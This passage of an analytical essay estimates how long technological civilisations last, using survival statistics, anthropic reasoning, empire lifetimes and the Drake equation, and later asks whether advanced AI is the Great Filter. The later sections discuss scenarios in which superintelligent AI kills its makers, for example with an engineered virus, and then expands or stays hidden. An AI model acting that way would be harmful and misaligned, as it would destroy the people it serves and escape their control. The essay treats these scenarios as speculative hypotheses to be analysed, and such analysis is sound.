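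Under the same prior, the chance of $m$ more years without the event is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. For a civilisation aged 100, this gives a 9.2% chance of another 1,000 years, and Gott's rule gives 9.1%. The two rules nearly agree because both start from almost no information. Before any trials, though, Laplace's rule gives inconsistent answers depending on the unit of time. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 1/2 for the first year if we count in years, but at 1/2 for the first decade if we count in decades. After 81 years without a catastrophe, the choice of unit hardly matters, since the chance of one in the next ten years is 11% counting in years and 10% counting in decades.

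A second method needs no prior. If the risk is $p$ a year, the chance of $n$ years without the event is $(1-p)^n$, which is roughly $e^{-pn}$. This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, so with 95% confidence

$$p \leq \frac{3}{n}$$

For the years since 1945, the bound is 3/81, or 3.7% a year. That is a weak guarantee, because a civilisation facing that risk would have only about a 2% chance of surviving the next century. The record also gives little evidence for one smaller risk over another. Civilisation would have had a 44% chance of getting through those 81 years if the risk were 1% a year, and 92% if it were 0.1%, so our survival favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Bringing the bound down to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

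Both calculations assume that the risk stays the same from year to year. A new technology may bring a danger that earlier years never tested, and then we have to start counting again. After five safe years, the 95% bound on the risk from a new technology is still 45% a year. (The $3/n$ shortcut would give 60%, because it is accurate only for longer records.)

### What survivors can learn from the past

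One reason to be suspicious of a clean record is that we could not have observed the end of our own civilisation. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who estimate a catastrophe's risk from its past frequency will underestimate that risk if the catastrophe could have prevented them from existing.

Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Indonesia, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years of human evolution, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 do, and humans survive on 50 of them. People are therefore alive on 550 planets, and geologists will find traces of an eruption on only 50 of them, or 9%. The true chance, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. If nobody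 could survive such an eruption, no geologist would find traces of one.

Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that we could not have found in our past. They point out that we could never discover that an object 100 kilometres wide had hit Earth within the last million years, because we wouldn't be here if one had. Few of the known craters are both large and recent, but we would see the same pattern if large impacts were rare, so the craters don't show how strong this selection effect is. Evidence from beyond Earth has less of this problem. Astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, or the stars that explode in other galaxies, and neither count depends on whether humans survived.

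Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow doesn't bias our estimates. He agrees that survivors are unlikely to find a deadly catastrophe in their past, but says that their survival is evidence that such catastrophes are rare, and that the two effects cancel out.

The cancellation is easy to check in the volcano example. Let $P$ be the chance of an eruption and $Q$ the chance of surviving one. Anyone who is alive and finds no eruption has learned two things, and the probability of both together is

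$$\underbrace{(1-P+PQ)}_{\text{humans survive}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1-P}{1-P+PQ}}_{\text{no eruption, given survival}} = 1-P$$

The chance of surviving an eruption, $Q$, no longer appears, so a clean record is as good evidence for humans as it would be for observers whom no eruption could kill. Suppose we think $P$ is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, and $Q$ is 10%. Given survival, the record is weak evidence, since 91% of survivors would have a clean record in the first case and 99% in the second. But survival is also evidence, because humans had a 55% chance of surviving in the first case and a 91% chance in the second. The likelihood of both surviving and having a clean record is therefore 50% in the first case and 90% in the second, which lowers the probability of the first, more dangerous case from 50% to 36%.

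The general model of Ćirković and colleagues has the same property. In that model there are $N$ occasions for a disaster, each of which happens with probability $\alpha$ and kills everyone with probability $\beta$. The probability that observers exist and have $k$ disasters in their past is

$$P(k, O \mid \alpha, \beta) = \binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}(1-\beta)^k$$

The deadliness of the disasters appears only in the last factor, which doesn't involve $\alpha$. With the uniform priors that Ćirković and colleagues chose, the best estimate of $\alpha$ is therefore $(k+1)/(N+2)$, which is Laplace's rule with no correction for the anthropic shadow. As they note, we still can't learn anything about $\beta$ from a clean record, because it contains no disasters whose deadliness we could observe.

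The shadow comes back if we treat our survival as guaranteed. Suppose there are so many planets that somebody survives somewhere whatever $P$ is, and our reference class contains only the survivors. We would then be like the sleeper in Balbi and Lingam's story, who always wakes to a white ball, and we would have to leave out the first factor in the volcano equation. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption would put the factor back, because more planets have survivors when $P$ is lower.

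We can avoid most of this dispute for the years since 1945. Someone already alive in 1945 could have written down how likely civilisation was to survive at each level of risk, then waited to see whether it did. Her survival was not guaranteed when she made the list, so it is ordinary evidence about the risk. The $3/n$ bound is weak, but not because of the anthropic shadow.

We have a much longer record for natural hazards. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated limits on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, based on the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were one in 14,000 per year, our chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. At one in 87,000, it would have been about 10%. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below one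 in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. They also found that these limits fit the extinction rates of other mammals.

Their result doesn't extend to new technologies, as they acknowledged. Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for 200,000 years but with nuclear weapons for only 81. By the $3/n$ rule, the upper limit on the yearly risk is about one in 67,000 for asteroids and volcanoes and one in 27 for nuclear weapons. Using the 200,000-year record for both would understate the upper limit for nuclear weapons by a factor of about 2,500.

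### How much a correlated sample is worth

Adding more cases would help, but it would help less the more closely the cases are related. If ten students copy their answers from the same classmate, a teacher who reads all ten papers learns little more than she would from one. Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation $r$, which is 0 if one case's lifetime is no guide to another's and 1 if all the lifetimes rise and fall together.

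Suppose we average the lifetimes of $n$ cases. Each lifetime has variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of how widely lifetimes are spread, and every pair has the same correlation $r$. There are $n$ cases and $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

If the cases were independent, the average of $m$ of them would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. We can set the two equal and solve for $m$, the effective sample size:

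$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten cases with a correlation of 0.5 are worth $10/5.5$, or about 1.8 independent ones. As $n$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $1/r$ and can never exceed it:

| Correlation $r$ | 10 cases | 41 cases | 324 cases | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 41 | 324 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 29 | 77 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 2 |

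Even a small correlation matters when there are many cases. With $r = 0.1$, going from 41 cases to 324 adds about as much information as one and a half independent cases would. The formula applies to any cases that share causes, including AI developers that buy their chips from the same supplier.

### How long states and empires have lasted

Past states have known beginnings and ends, so several researchers have used them to estimate how long complex societies survive. Shermer (2002), in *Why ET Hasn't Called*, proposed replacing the usual guesses about $L$ in the Drake equation with a historical average. He found that 60 civilisations, from Sumer to modern states, lasted a mean of about 420 years. The 28 that arose after the fall of Rome averaged about 305 years. He counted societies that still exist as though they had just ended, which makes the average too short for the same reason as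 with the light bulbs.

Arbesman (2011) looked at the distribution of lifetimes, as well as their mean, for 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, whose dates the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve with a mean of about 220 years, as we would expect if every empire faced the same risk of ending each year, about 0.45%, however old it was. Two other curves fitted the data better, but they needed two adjustable numbers instead of one, so Arbesman preferred the simpler one.

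Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found a different pattern in a larger sample in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they applied it to 324 premodern states in one database and 291 societies in another. In both, the risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. The human risk of death has no such plateau at the ages most people reach. It doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

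Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, again found constant risk, in a sample of 168 empires. The empires lasted a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. An exponential distribution with that mean has a median of 207, so the fit looks good. A statistical test gave a $p$-value of 0.71, which means that samples drawn from a true exponential curve would often fit it no better than this. Ciliberti notes that this is only a lack of evidence against constant risk. The test was also lenient, because he estimated the curve's mean from the same data.

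The conflict between these studies may be smaller than it seems. One of the curves that fitted Arbesman's data better was a gamma distribution, which can describe a risk that rises at first and then levels off, the pattern Scheffer and colleagues found. With only 41 empires, that pattern would be hard to distinguish from constant risk.

Missing data could also produce the rise. Suppose states face a constant risk and last 220 years on average. About 20% of them would end within 50 years. If historians had no record of half of these, only 11% of the states on record would have ended that early, and young states would look safer than they were. Empires are especially prone to this problem, because a state that collapses young may never grow large enough to count as an empire.

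Differences in fragility between states have the opposite effect. The fragile ones tend to end first, which lowers the average risk among the states that remain, even if no individual state becomes safer. The average risk across a sample could therefore stay constant even if each state grew weaker with age.

Other political records show more patterns. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, and that half ended within ten years. *Cliophysics*, a study of African governments, found that in many countries the risk of regime change was high at first, then low, then high again, while other countries showed different patterns.

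Gott's rule requires the risk of ending to keep falling with age, but Arbesman, Scheffer and colleagues, and Ciliberti did not find that pattern in past states and empires. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, links Gott's argument to Nassim Taleb's idea that the longer a civilisation, or anything else that doesn't naturally perish, has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. Under Gott's rule, a 50-year-old empire has a 20% chance of lasting another 200 years, and a 1,000-year-old empire has an 83% chance. If the risk is constant and the mean lifetime is the one Ciliberti found, both have a 51% chance. Gott could fairly reply that his rule is for cases where we don't know how lifetimes are distributed, and that we now have some idea of the distribution for empires.

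### Galton's problem

In the late 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of about 350 societies showing that certain marriage customs tended to occur together. Francis Galton, who was in the audience, asked how many of the societies were independent. If several had copied a custom from the same neighbour, Tylor had counted one invention many times. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

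The same problem applies to states, whose ends can be as closely connected as their customs. In the twelfth century BC, a network of Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean broke down within a few decades. A database that lists six of them would contain six ends, but if the correlation between those ends were 0.9, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent cases.

Correlation on that scale can't apply to every pair, since an early Egyptian dynasty and a medieval Korean kingdom had little in common. A more realistic model groups states into clusters. If the 324 states in Scheffer and colleagues' sample formed 27 clusters of 12, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each cluster and none between clusters, each cluster would provide about as much information as 1.8 independent states, and the whole sample about as much as 50. The cluster sizes and correlations here are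 invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real correlations. For a smaller sample, the uncertainty could be large. The standard error of Arbesman's mean would be about 34 years if his 41 empires were independent, and about 77 years if every pair had a correlation of 0.1.

The same society can also appear several times in the data. *Resilience* describes the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States, who went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Population and harvests fell each time, and each recovery was slower than the last. If an earlier crisis made a later one harder to survive, the four crises are not independent tests of how a farming society copes.

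Dependence can also make lifetimes less alike. In the computer simulations in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, only about 30% of states collapsed from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. When one state annexes another, the first may last longer because the second has ended. Their lifetimes would then be negatively correlated, and the formula would give an effective sample size larger than the number of states. The average lifetime would be easier to estimate, but we couldn't use it to predict how long a state would last without neighbours, and our planet's technological civilisation has none.

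### When a state ends and civilisation continues

Even a perfect set of independent states might not be a suitable reference class. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) describes how he built the database from which Scheffer and colleagues took their 324 states. A state's recorded end could be the collapse of a whole society, a change in the form of government, as when the Roman Republic became an empire, or a coup that installed a new dynasty. He writes that the database would be far more useful if it separated real collapses from changes of ruling elite.

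Kemp also left out 30 societies because he was unsure whether they were states or when they began and ended. They include the Maya, Minoan Crete, Rapa Nui (Easter Island) and the Indus Valley civilisation. These four are among the best-known examples of collapse, so the database may be missing some of the cases most relevant to the end of a civilisation.

The averages also depend on where historians decide one state ends and the next begins. In Ciliberti's sample, the Roman and Byzantine Empires are single states that each lasted just over 1,000 years, while every Chinese dynasty is a separate state. Half of all Chinese emperors' reigns ended within ten years, but the succession of emperors continued from 221 BC until the early twentieth century. Writing, farming and metalworking also survived the fall of each dynasty.

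A technological civilisation made up of many states can survive the loss of any one of them. If there are ten states, each with a constant risk of ending and a mean lifetime of 298 years, each has about a 29% chance of ending within a century. The chance that all ten end in the same century is about four in a million if their fates are independent, but 29% if one shared cause would end them all together. The individual lifetimes are the same in both cases, so someone with only a list of lifetimes couldn't tell which of the two chances applied.

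Correlation between states therefore largely determines whether the ends of individual states could together end a civilisation. Resilience reports the concern that modern states are more closely connected than premodern ones, so that instability in a superpower could spread across borders. The records of separate ancient empires don't measure that danger, and Shermer's 420 years is a poor estimate of $L$ even if it is a fair estimate of how long states last.

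### Dependence between planets

Galton's question will also apply to any other civilisations astronomers find, because civilisations on different planets could share hazards without ever making contact. Ćirković and colleagues mention the hypothesis that a gamma-ray burst, an extremely powerful cosmic explosion, could cause a mass extinction on Earth if it happened in the Milky Way. A burst that reached several inhabited planets could end several civilisations, and their lifetimes would then be correlated, much like those of the Bronze Age states.

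The most extreme shared hazard is vacuum decay. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its most stable state, and that a bubble of more stable space could form and expand, destroying everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders were very unlikely to trigger vacuum decay, because cosmic rays had struck Earth and the Moon with far more energy for 4.5 billion years without triggering it. Ćirković and colleagues object that we could not have observed any other outcome. By Thomas's reasoning, our survival should still count as evidence.

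In 2005, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark avoided the objection by using Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would seldom last long enough to produce any. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated that vacuum decay starts somewhere in a volume the size of the Milky Way less than once in a billion years. Their argument assumes that Earth's formation date is typical for an inhabited planet, and astronomers can compare that date with the estimated ages of other planets.

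When cases share a cause, each one is a better guide to the others, so extra cases add less. If every civilisation discovered the same fatal technology at the same stage, we could learn almost everything about the rest from one complete history, and a hundred more would add almost nothing. Gerig's calculation where all civilisations share one fate describes this situation. We can't learn about other civilisations this way because the one history we have is incomplete.

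Civilisations might also prevent one another from lasting, as the expanding civilisations in Hanson's model would. Suppose 100 civilisations arise in a galaxy, and the first to expand destroys or absorbs the other 99 while they are young. An astronomer who treated these as 100 independent cases would wrongly conclude that a young civilisation has a 99% chance of destroying itself. None of them destroyed itself, and any of the 99 might have lasted millions of years on its own.

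## Civilisations that build advanced AI

The estimates so far are for technological civilisations in general. An AI-building civilisation, which creates AI more capable than its makers, is a special case, and the average for a whole class can be badly wrong for part of it. Suppose technological civilisations last 1,000 years on average and one in ten builds such AI. The builders' average could be almost 10,000 years, if all the others end very early, or little more than a century.

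We have not observed the full lifetime of any civilisation that built advanced AI. Advanced AI could shorten a civilisation's lifetime by giving it new weapons or by turning against it. It could also lengthen that lifetime by helping to prevent other disasters or settle other planets. Our first century of technology is poor evidence about which effect is larger, because we spent nearly all of it without advanced AI.

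The distinction between technological civilisations and those that build advanced AI would hardly matter if almost every technological civilisation built it early on, since the two classes would then have nearly the same members. Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, assumes that they do build it early and concludes that technological civilisations typically last less than 200 years.

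### Garrett's 200 years

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes AI as the Great Filter and describes two dangers. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups will probably use it as a weapon, and its speed could turn a minor conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. A later superintelligence might not need its makers. It could regard them as a nuisance that uses energy and takes up space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

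Settling other planets would reduce the danger, because a disaster on one planet would leave people on the others who could learn from it. But Garrett thinks AI will arrive first, because it advances mainly through computation, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the harshness of space. He reports predictions that AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. If disaster always strikes between the two, a civilisation communicates by radio for only about 100 to 200 years.

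He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. He takes the product of the three astronomical factors to be about 0.1 a year, and the product of the three factors for life, intelligence and technology to be another 0.1, which gives

$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

With $L$ between 100 and 200 years, there are only one or two civilisations in the Galaxy at a time, which fits our failure to find any.

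Garrett derives only the figure of one or two civilisations. The lifetime comes from his assumptions that other civilisations exist, that they develop superintelligence early and before they settle other planets, and that it then destroys almost all of them. He takes this order of events from our own history, in which neither superintelligence nor the settlement of another planet has happened yet.

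These assumptions are consistent with the silence, but that gives them little support. Garrett calls 0.1 a highly optimistic value for the three biological and social factors, and says that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If their product were one in a million, a new civilisation would appear every ten million years, and the Galaxy would usually contain no civilisations even if each one lasted a million years.

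Radio searches would also miss most civilisations even if they were long-lived. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation a century, a mean lifetime of a million years would mean 10,000 civilisations among the Galaxy's 300 billion stars. A search of 1,000 random stars would have a 99.997% chance of missing them all.

Garrett's optimistic rate also makes his filter harder to believe. At one new civilisation a century, 50 million would have appeared in the Galaxy over the past five billion years. If even one in 1,000 had settled other planets before building superintelligence, 50,000 would have escaped the filter, and any of them could have spread across the Galaxy since. For the filter to work, AI would have to destroy almost every civilisation, and we have no reason to expect such consistency from a process that involves politics, war and engineering mistakes.

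### Gone, or just out of sight

A year later Garrett used the same equation to support a much more cheerful explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argues that civilisations may last for a very long time but soon switch to technologies that we can't detect. He treats a civilisation's technological level $K$ as a quantity that grows exponentially at a rate $\alpha$. Our instruments can detect it only while $K$ lies between a minimum and a maximum, so the time for which it is detectable is

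$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

He guesses that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, so the window of detection lasts about 20 times as long as it takes technology to double:

| Rate of progress | Doubling time | Detectable for |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, as before industry | 100 years | 2,000 years |
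| Moderate, as in the late 20th century | 25 years | 500 years |
| Rapid, as in the early AI era | 5 years | 100 years |
| Driven by superintelligence | Under 1 year | Under 20 years |

The length of each window depends little on the guess of a millionfold range, since a range a billion times wider would make each window only 2.5 times as long. It depends much more on the doubling times, which are rough. The first two come from the inventor Buckminster Fuller's estimate of how fast human knowledge used to double. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, gives the same four windows and acknowledges that growth may not be steady.

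Garrett then replaces $L$ in the Drake equation with the window. A window of 100 to 200 years again gives one or two detectable civilisations, so his two explanations predict the same number. Suppose a new civilisation appears every century. If each one dies after 150 years, one or two exist at any time and we could detect them. If each lasts a million years but is detectable for only 150, about 10,000 exist and we could still detect only one or two. A search that finds nothing is equally likely in both cases, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged, even though a civilisation of our age would have 50 more years in the first case and almost a million in the second.

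Garrett's main evidence that civilisations go quiet is our own radio use. From about 1930 to 1990, a small number of powerful transmitters produced most of Earth's signal, on narrow bands that astronomers could easily recognise. Since then we have moved to huge numbers of weak digital devices that spread their signals over wide bands, which makes us harder to find by the usual method. But Garrett also cites simulations in which the combined leakage from mobile networks and radar would still be detectable to a more advanced civilisation.

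Any civilisation that uses energy gives off heat, even if it has abandoned radio. Garrett recommends looking for this heat, and for large structures that might last millions of years. He also mentions automatic beacons that could keep transmitting long after their builders lost interest in radio. These searches could help distinguish between his two explanations, because only one implies thousands of living civilisations that might leave such traces. Finding no traces would count somewhat against the hidden civilisations, but it would also fit a Galaxy where hardly any civilisations ever arose.

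### AI that outlives its makers

Garrett writes in his 2024 paper that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to exploring space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. This is a problem for his argument, because if superintelligent machines usually kill their makers and survive, the Galaxy should contain many of them.

Hanson made the objection in passing in a blog post about the Great Filter, writing that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Lewis (2015) developed it in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. A hostile AI that took over its region of space would count as the lasting, expanding life that we don't see. If civilisations like ours were common and usually ended this way, we would see their machines, or the machines would already have destroyed us.

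Two common beliefs, that most of the filter lies ahead of us and that AI will destroy us and then expand, are therefore in tension. The more of the filter you think lies ahead, the less of it you can attribute to expanding AI. If you are confident in the second belief, you should think that most of the filter is behind us. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a post only a few sentences long, argues that AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before AI. It concludes that, as we may be about to build AI ourselves, the filter must already be behind us unless AI is much harder to build than it looks.

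The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes the objection stronger. *SIA says AI is no big threat* points out that if an AI from Earth were going to fill the reachable universe, our star would be the first in our region to get through the whole filter, and all the filter's difficulty would lie in the steps we have already taken. Very few planets would then have people like us, and SIA counts against hypotheses that imply this. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore worry more about a late filter, as Grace argued, but less about a disaster in which AI spreads through the universe.

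How much the silence tells us depends on how many civilisations built advanced AI before us. If $n$ of them did so near enough for us to see the results, and each had a probability $x$ of releasing AI that expanded visibly, the chance that we would see nothing is

$$(1-x)^n$$

With 100 such civilisations, we could be 95% confident that $x$ is below about 3%. With only one, the upper bound would be 95%, and with none we would learn nothing about $x$. On Garrett's optimistic figures, there would have been 50 million in our Galaxy alone, which would put $x$ below about six in 100 million. The objection therefore seriously weakens his version of the filter, but it doesn't apply if we are the first.

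For this reason, we can't infer from the silence that AI is safe. Lewis notes that intelligent life could be extremely rare while any civilisation that did arise still had only a one-in-ten chance of surviving its own AI. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* overlooks this possibility. It argues from the Copernican principle that something must limit our growth before we expand by another five to seven orders of magnitude, because otherwise we would be unique. This makes an AI that consumes resources without limit improbable, though the post accepts that the limit might be self-destruction. A reader asks in a comment why we shouldn't conclude from the silence that we *are* unique, at least in the part of the universe we can see. This objection seems right, because the post uses the silence as evidence against expanding AI but not against the many other civilisations that its argument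 needs.

An invented example shows where the probability goes. Suppose that if civilisations like ours are common, there are a million times as many of them as if they are rare:

| Hypothesis | Before looking | After seeing no one | With SIA as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations like ours are rare | 50% | 62.5% | Almost 0% |
| They are common, and most release AI that expands visibly | 20% | 0% | 0% |
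| They are common, and nearly all die out leaving nothing that expands | 20% | 25% | 67% |
| They are common, and last without being visible | 10% | 12.5% | 33% |

AI could still be the cause of death in the third row, as long as it never expanded afterwards.

### How destructive AI could leave no trace

AI may not want to expand through space. The astrophysicist Sergei Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will hand more of their strategic decisions to AI, which will see no point in a galactic empire if people wanted one mainly for prestige or romance. Comments on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* suggest other reasons AI might not expand. For example, its makers might have restricted it to one source of materials, or travel between stars might be too difficult for any machine.

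Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, agrees with Popov about prestige but doubts that every AI would stay at home. A civilisation confined to one planetary system could lose everything in a single catastrophe, so it has a reason to keep backups elsewhere. He expresses this as a condition:

$$pV > c$$

Here $p$ is the probability of such a catastrophe in the next billion years, $V$ is the value the civilisation places on surviving it, and $c$ is the share of its energy budget that the backups would use. He imagines 10-kilogram probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Each would carry about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. At one probe a year, this kinetic energy would be about one part in seven billion of the energy budget of a civilisation using $10^{16}$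 watts.

Probes would take so few resources that almost any concern for the future would justify sending some, and a single such civilisation could seed a large region. But the condition leaves out the danger that self-copying probes might develop aims of their own and return as rivals. Ivliev expects a careful AI to keep tight control over copying. An AI that doubted its control over machines thousands of years away might reasonably send none.

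Ivliev thinks the expansion would be hard to see. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. If each probe that arrived used local materials to make two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. They could spend most of their time dormant, signal rarely and give off little heat. An infrared survey he cites found no galaxies in which a civilisation was obviously using much of the starlight, but it couldn't have detected probes like these.

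*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) argues that AI may already be everywhere. Such an AI would spread over tens of thousands of light years to protect itself from exploding stars, and would be too diffuse for us to notice. It would probably ignore biological life or study it from a distance.

Ivliev rejects this conclusion. He argues that if an old civilisation within reach of us had started to expand, there should be quiet probes in or near the Solar System, and nobody has found one. He infers that no such civilisation built AI-run industry that could maintain and extend itself beyond its home planet. He puts the filter before that stage, which he thinks we might reach in 50 to 200 years. His paper therefore supports only part of the reply to Hanson and Lewis. It shows that expansion could be hard to see, but he still infers from the lack of evidence that it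 hasn't happened here.

His own numbers may not support so strong an inference. A billion probes could cover only about one in 300 of the Galaxy's stars, so the Solar System would probably have none unless the senders favoured planets with life or kept sending probes for much longer. Ivliev also acknowledges that searches for alien objects in the Solar System are underdeveloped. A small, inactive probe on an asteroid could easily have gone unnoticed.

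Quiet expansion also fits poorly with one of the main reasons for expecting AI to kill its makers, which is that it would want all the matter and energy it could get. Such an AI would presumably go on to take the rest of its planetary system and then other stars. An AI content with a few dormant probes would have less reason to kill its makers for resources. It might still kill them to protect itself or by accident, but anyone who explains the silence this way has to say why an AI that destroyed its makers would then expand so little.

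AI might instead fail along with its makers, as it does in Garrett's nuclear war. Today's AI depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, so a disaster that killed everyone in the near future would probably stop the machines too. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes a slower version in which populations shrink and machines take over more of the work, but remain tools and stop when the last people are gone. Dougan infers from the silence that machines never become conscious, since conscious machines would have colonised the Galaxy. But a machine wouldn't need to be conscious to copy itself and travel, and the silence may only mean that few civilisations have ever built machines.

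This reply avoids the visibility objection, but it requires AI to become dangerous enough to end a civilisation before the AI can survive without it, and the disaster must happen in that interval almost every time. A comment on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* similarly suggests that species die out when they are on the verge of developing AI. Another reader doubts this, because different civilisations would probably discover technologies in different orders, so one fatal technology is unlikely to come just before AI in all of them.

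We may also be unable to see expanding AI because nobody can evolve where it has already been. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* considers an extreme case in which AI can expand faster than light. The first civilisation to build it would then end all life everywhere, so anyone looking at the sky would be the first, or nearly the first, and would see no sign of others. The post calls this very speculative and notes that faster-than-light travel may be impossible, the universe may be too large to fill, and AI may not always be fatal.

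A weaker version needs no new physics. If AI set out from a billion light years away at 99% of the speed of light, the light from its departure would reach us only about ten million years before the AI did. We would see no sign of it for 99% of its journey. Hanson and colleagues describe this situation in their model of loud civilisations. This delay could hide AI that started far away and recently, but not the millions of older cases in our own Galaxy that Garrett's figures imply.

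### If technological species turn into machines

Whitmire excludes machine civilisations from his reference class because we would be atypical if most technological species were non-biological. He uses this possibility to decide who belongs in the class, although it is a reason to doubt that we are typical.

Suppose that a new technological species appears every century and stays biological for 200 years, and that one in ten leaves a machine successor that lasts a million years. At any moment there would be about two biological civilisations and 1,000 machine ones. If the reference class includes machines, only about one in 500 of its members is biological like us, and Whitmire can no longer assume that we are typical.

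If AI successors don't belong in the reference class, a lineage that becomes AI leaves the class at that moment, just as if it had died out. A naturalist who studied only caterpillars, and recorded each one as lost when it became a butterfly, would correctly conclude that caterpillars last a few weeks but wouldn't learn how long the insect lives. Similarly, Whitmire could be right that biological technological civilisations last only a few centuries, but that wouldn't tell us how long technological civilisations last in general.

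The restriction also weakens his argument that technological species destroy their biospheres. He rejected the rival explanation for our being first, that technological species survive and prevent any others from evolving, because it would make us unusually young. But if machines replaced every technological species after 200 years and occupied its planet for the next billion years, every biological technological species would be both first and young, as we are. The machines' great age wouldn't make us atypical, because they aren't in his reference class. Replacement therefore explains both facts as well as extinction does, without requiring the biosphere to die.

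Whitmire could include machines in the reference class and treat the fact that we are biological as evidence that machine successors are rare. But this would be the same inference from the self-sampling assumption that made a future full of AI observers improbable, and it uses no evidence about AI. Neither version of the class distinguishes civilisations whose machines replaced them peacefully from those whose machines killed them, though the difference would matter a great deal to the people concerned.

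### When the clock starts

An estimate based on age also depends on what we take to be the beginning. Gott's rule gives these results for several possible starting points:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Time left (95% range) | Chance of another 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 years | 0.1 to 156 years | 4% |
| Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 years | 0.4 to 546 years | 12% |
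| The Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, 1956 | 70 years | 1.8 to 2,730 years | 41% |
| Electronic technology | 100 years | 2.6 to 3,900 years | 50% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 7,700 to 11.7 million years | 99.97% |

The last row uses a more recent estimate of our species' age than Gott's 200,000 years. By the same rule, an "AI era" that began with ChatGPT has a 20% chance of ending within the next year, while our species has about a one in 300,000 chance of going extinct in that time.

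The AI era could end because people lost interest in AI or replaced it with something better. The two figures would conflict only if the end of the AI era were also the end of humanity, and nothing in Gott's rule supports that assumption.

The shortest estimate also breaks the rule's condition that we observe at a random moment. People are asking how long AI-building civilisations last because powerful AI has just arrived, so they are in much the same position as Gott's wedding guests. The estimate for the species avoids that problem, but nearly all of the species' 300,000 years passed without advanced AI, so our survival so far is not evidence that we would survive it.

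People disagree about whether we have built AI more capable than ourselves. If we haven't, our age as an AI-building civilisation is zero, and Gott's rule can't estimate how long we will last as one, because it works by multiplying that age.

### Technological adolescence

Some of the people building advanced AI describe it as a dangerous stage in the life of a civilisation. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay on the subject, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. The essay begins with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer who has detected a signal from another civilisation is asked what one question she would put to it. She would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei thinks the question fits our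 present situation with AI. According to Kahn, he warns that we are about to gain enormous power and that it is unclear whether our institutions are mature enough to handle it.

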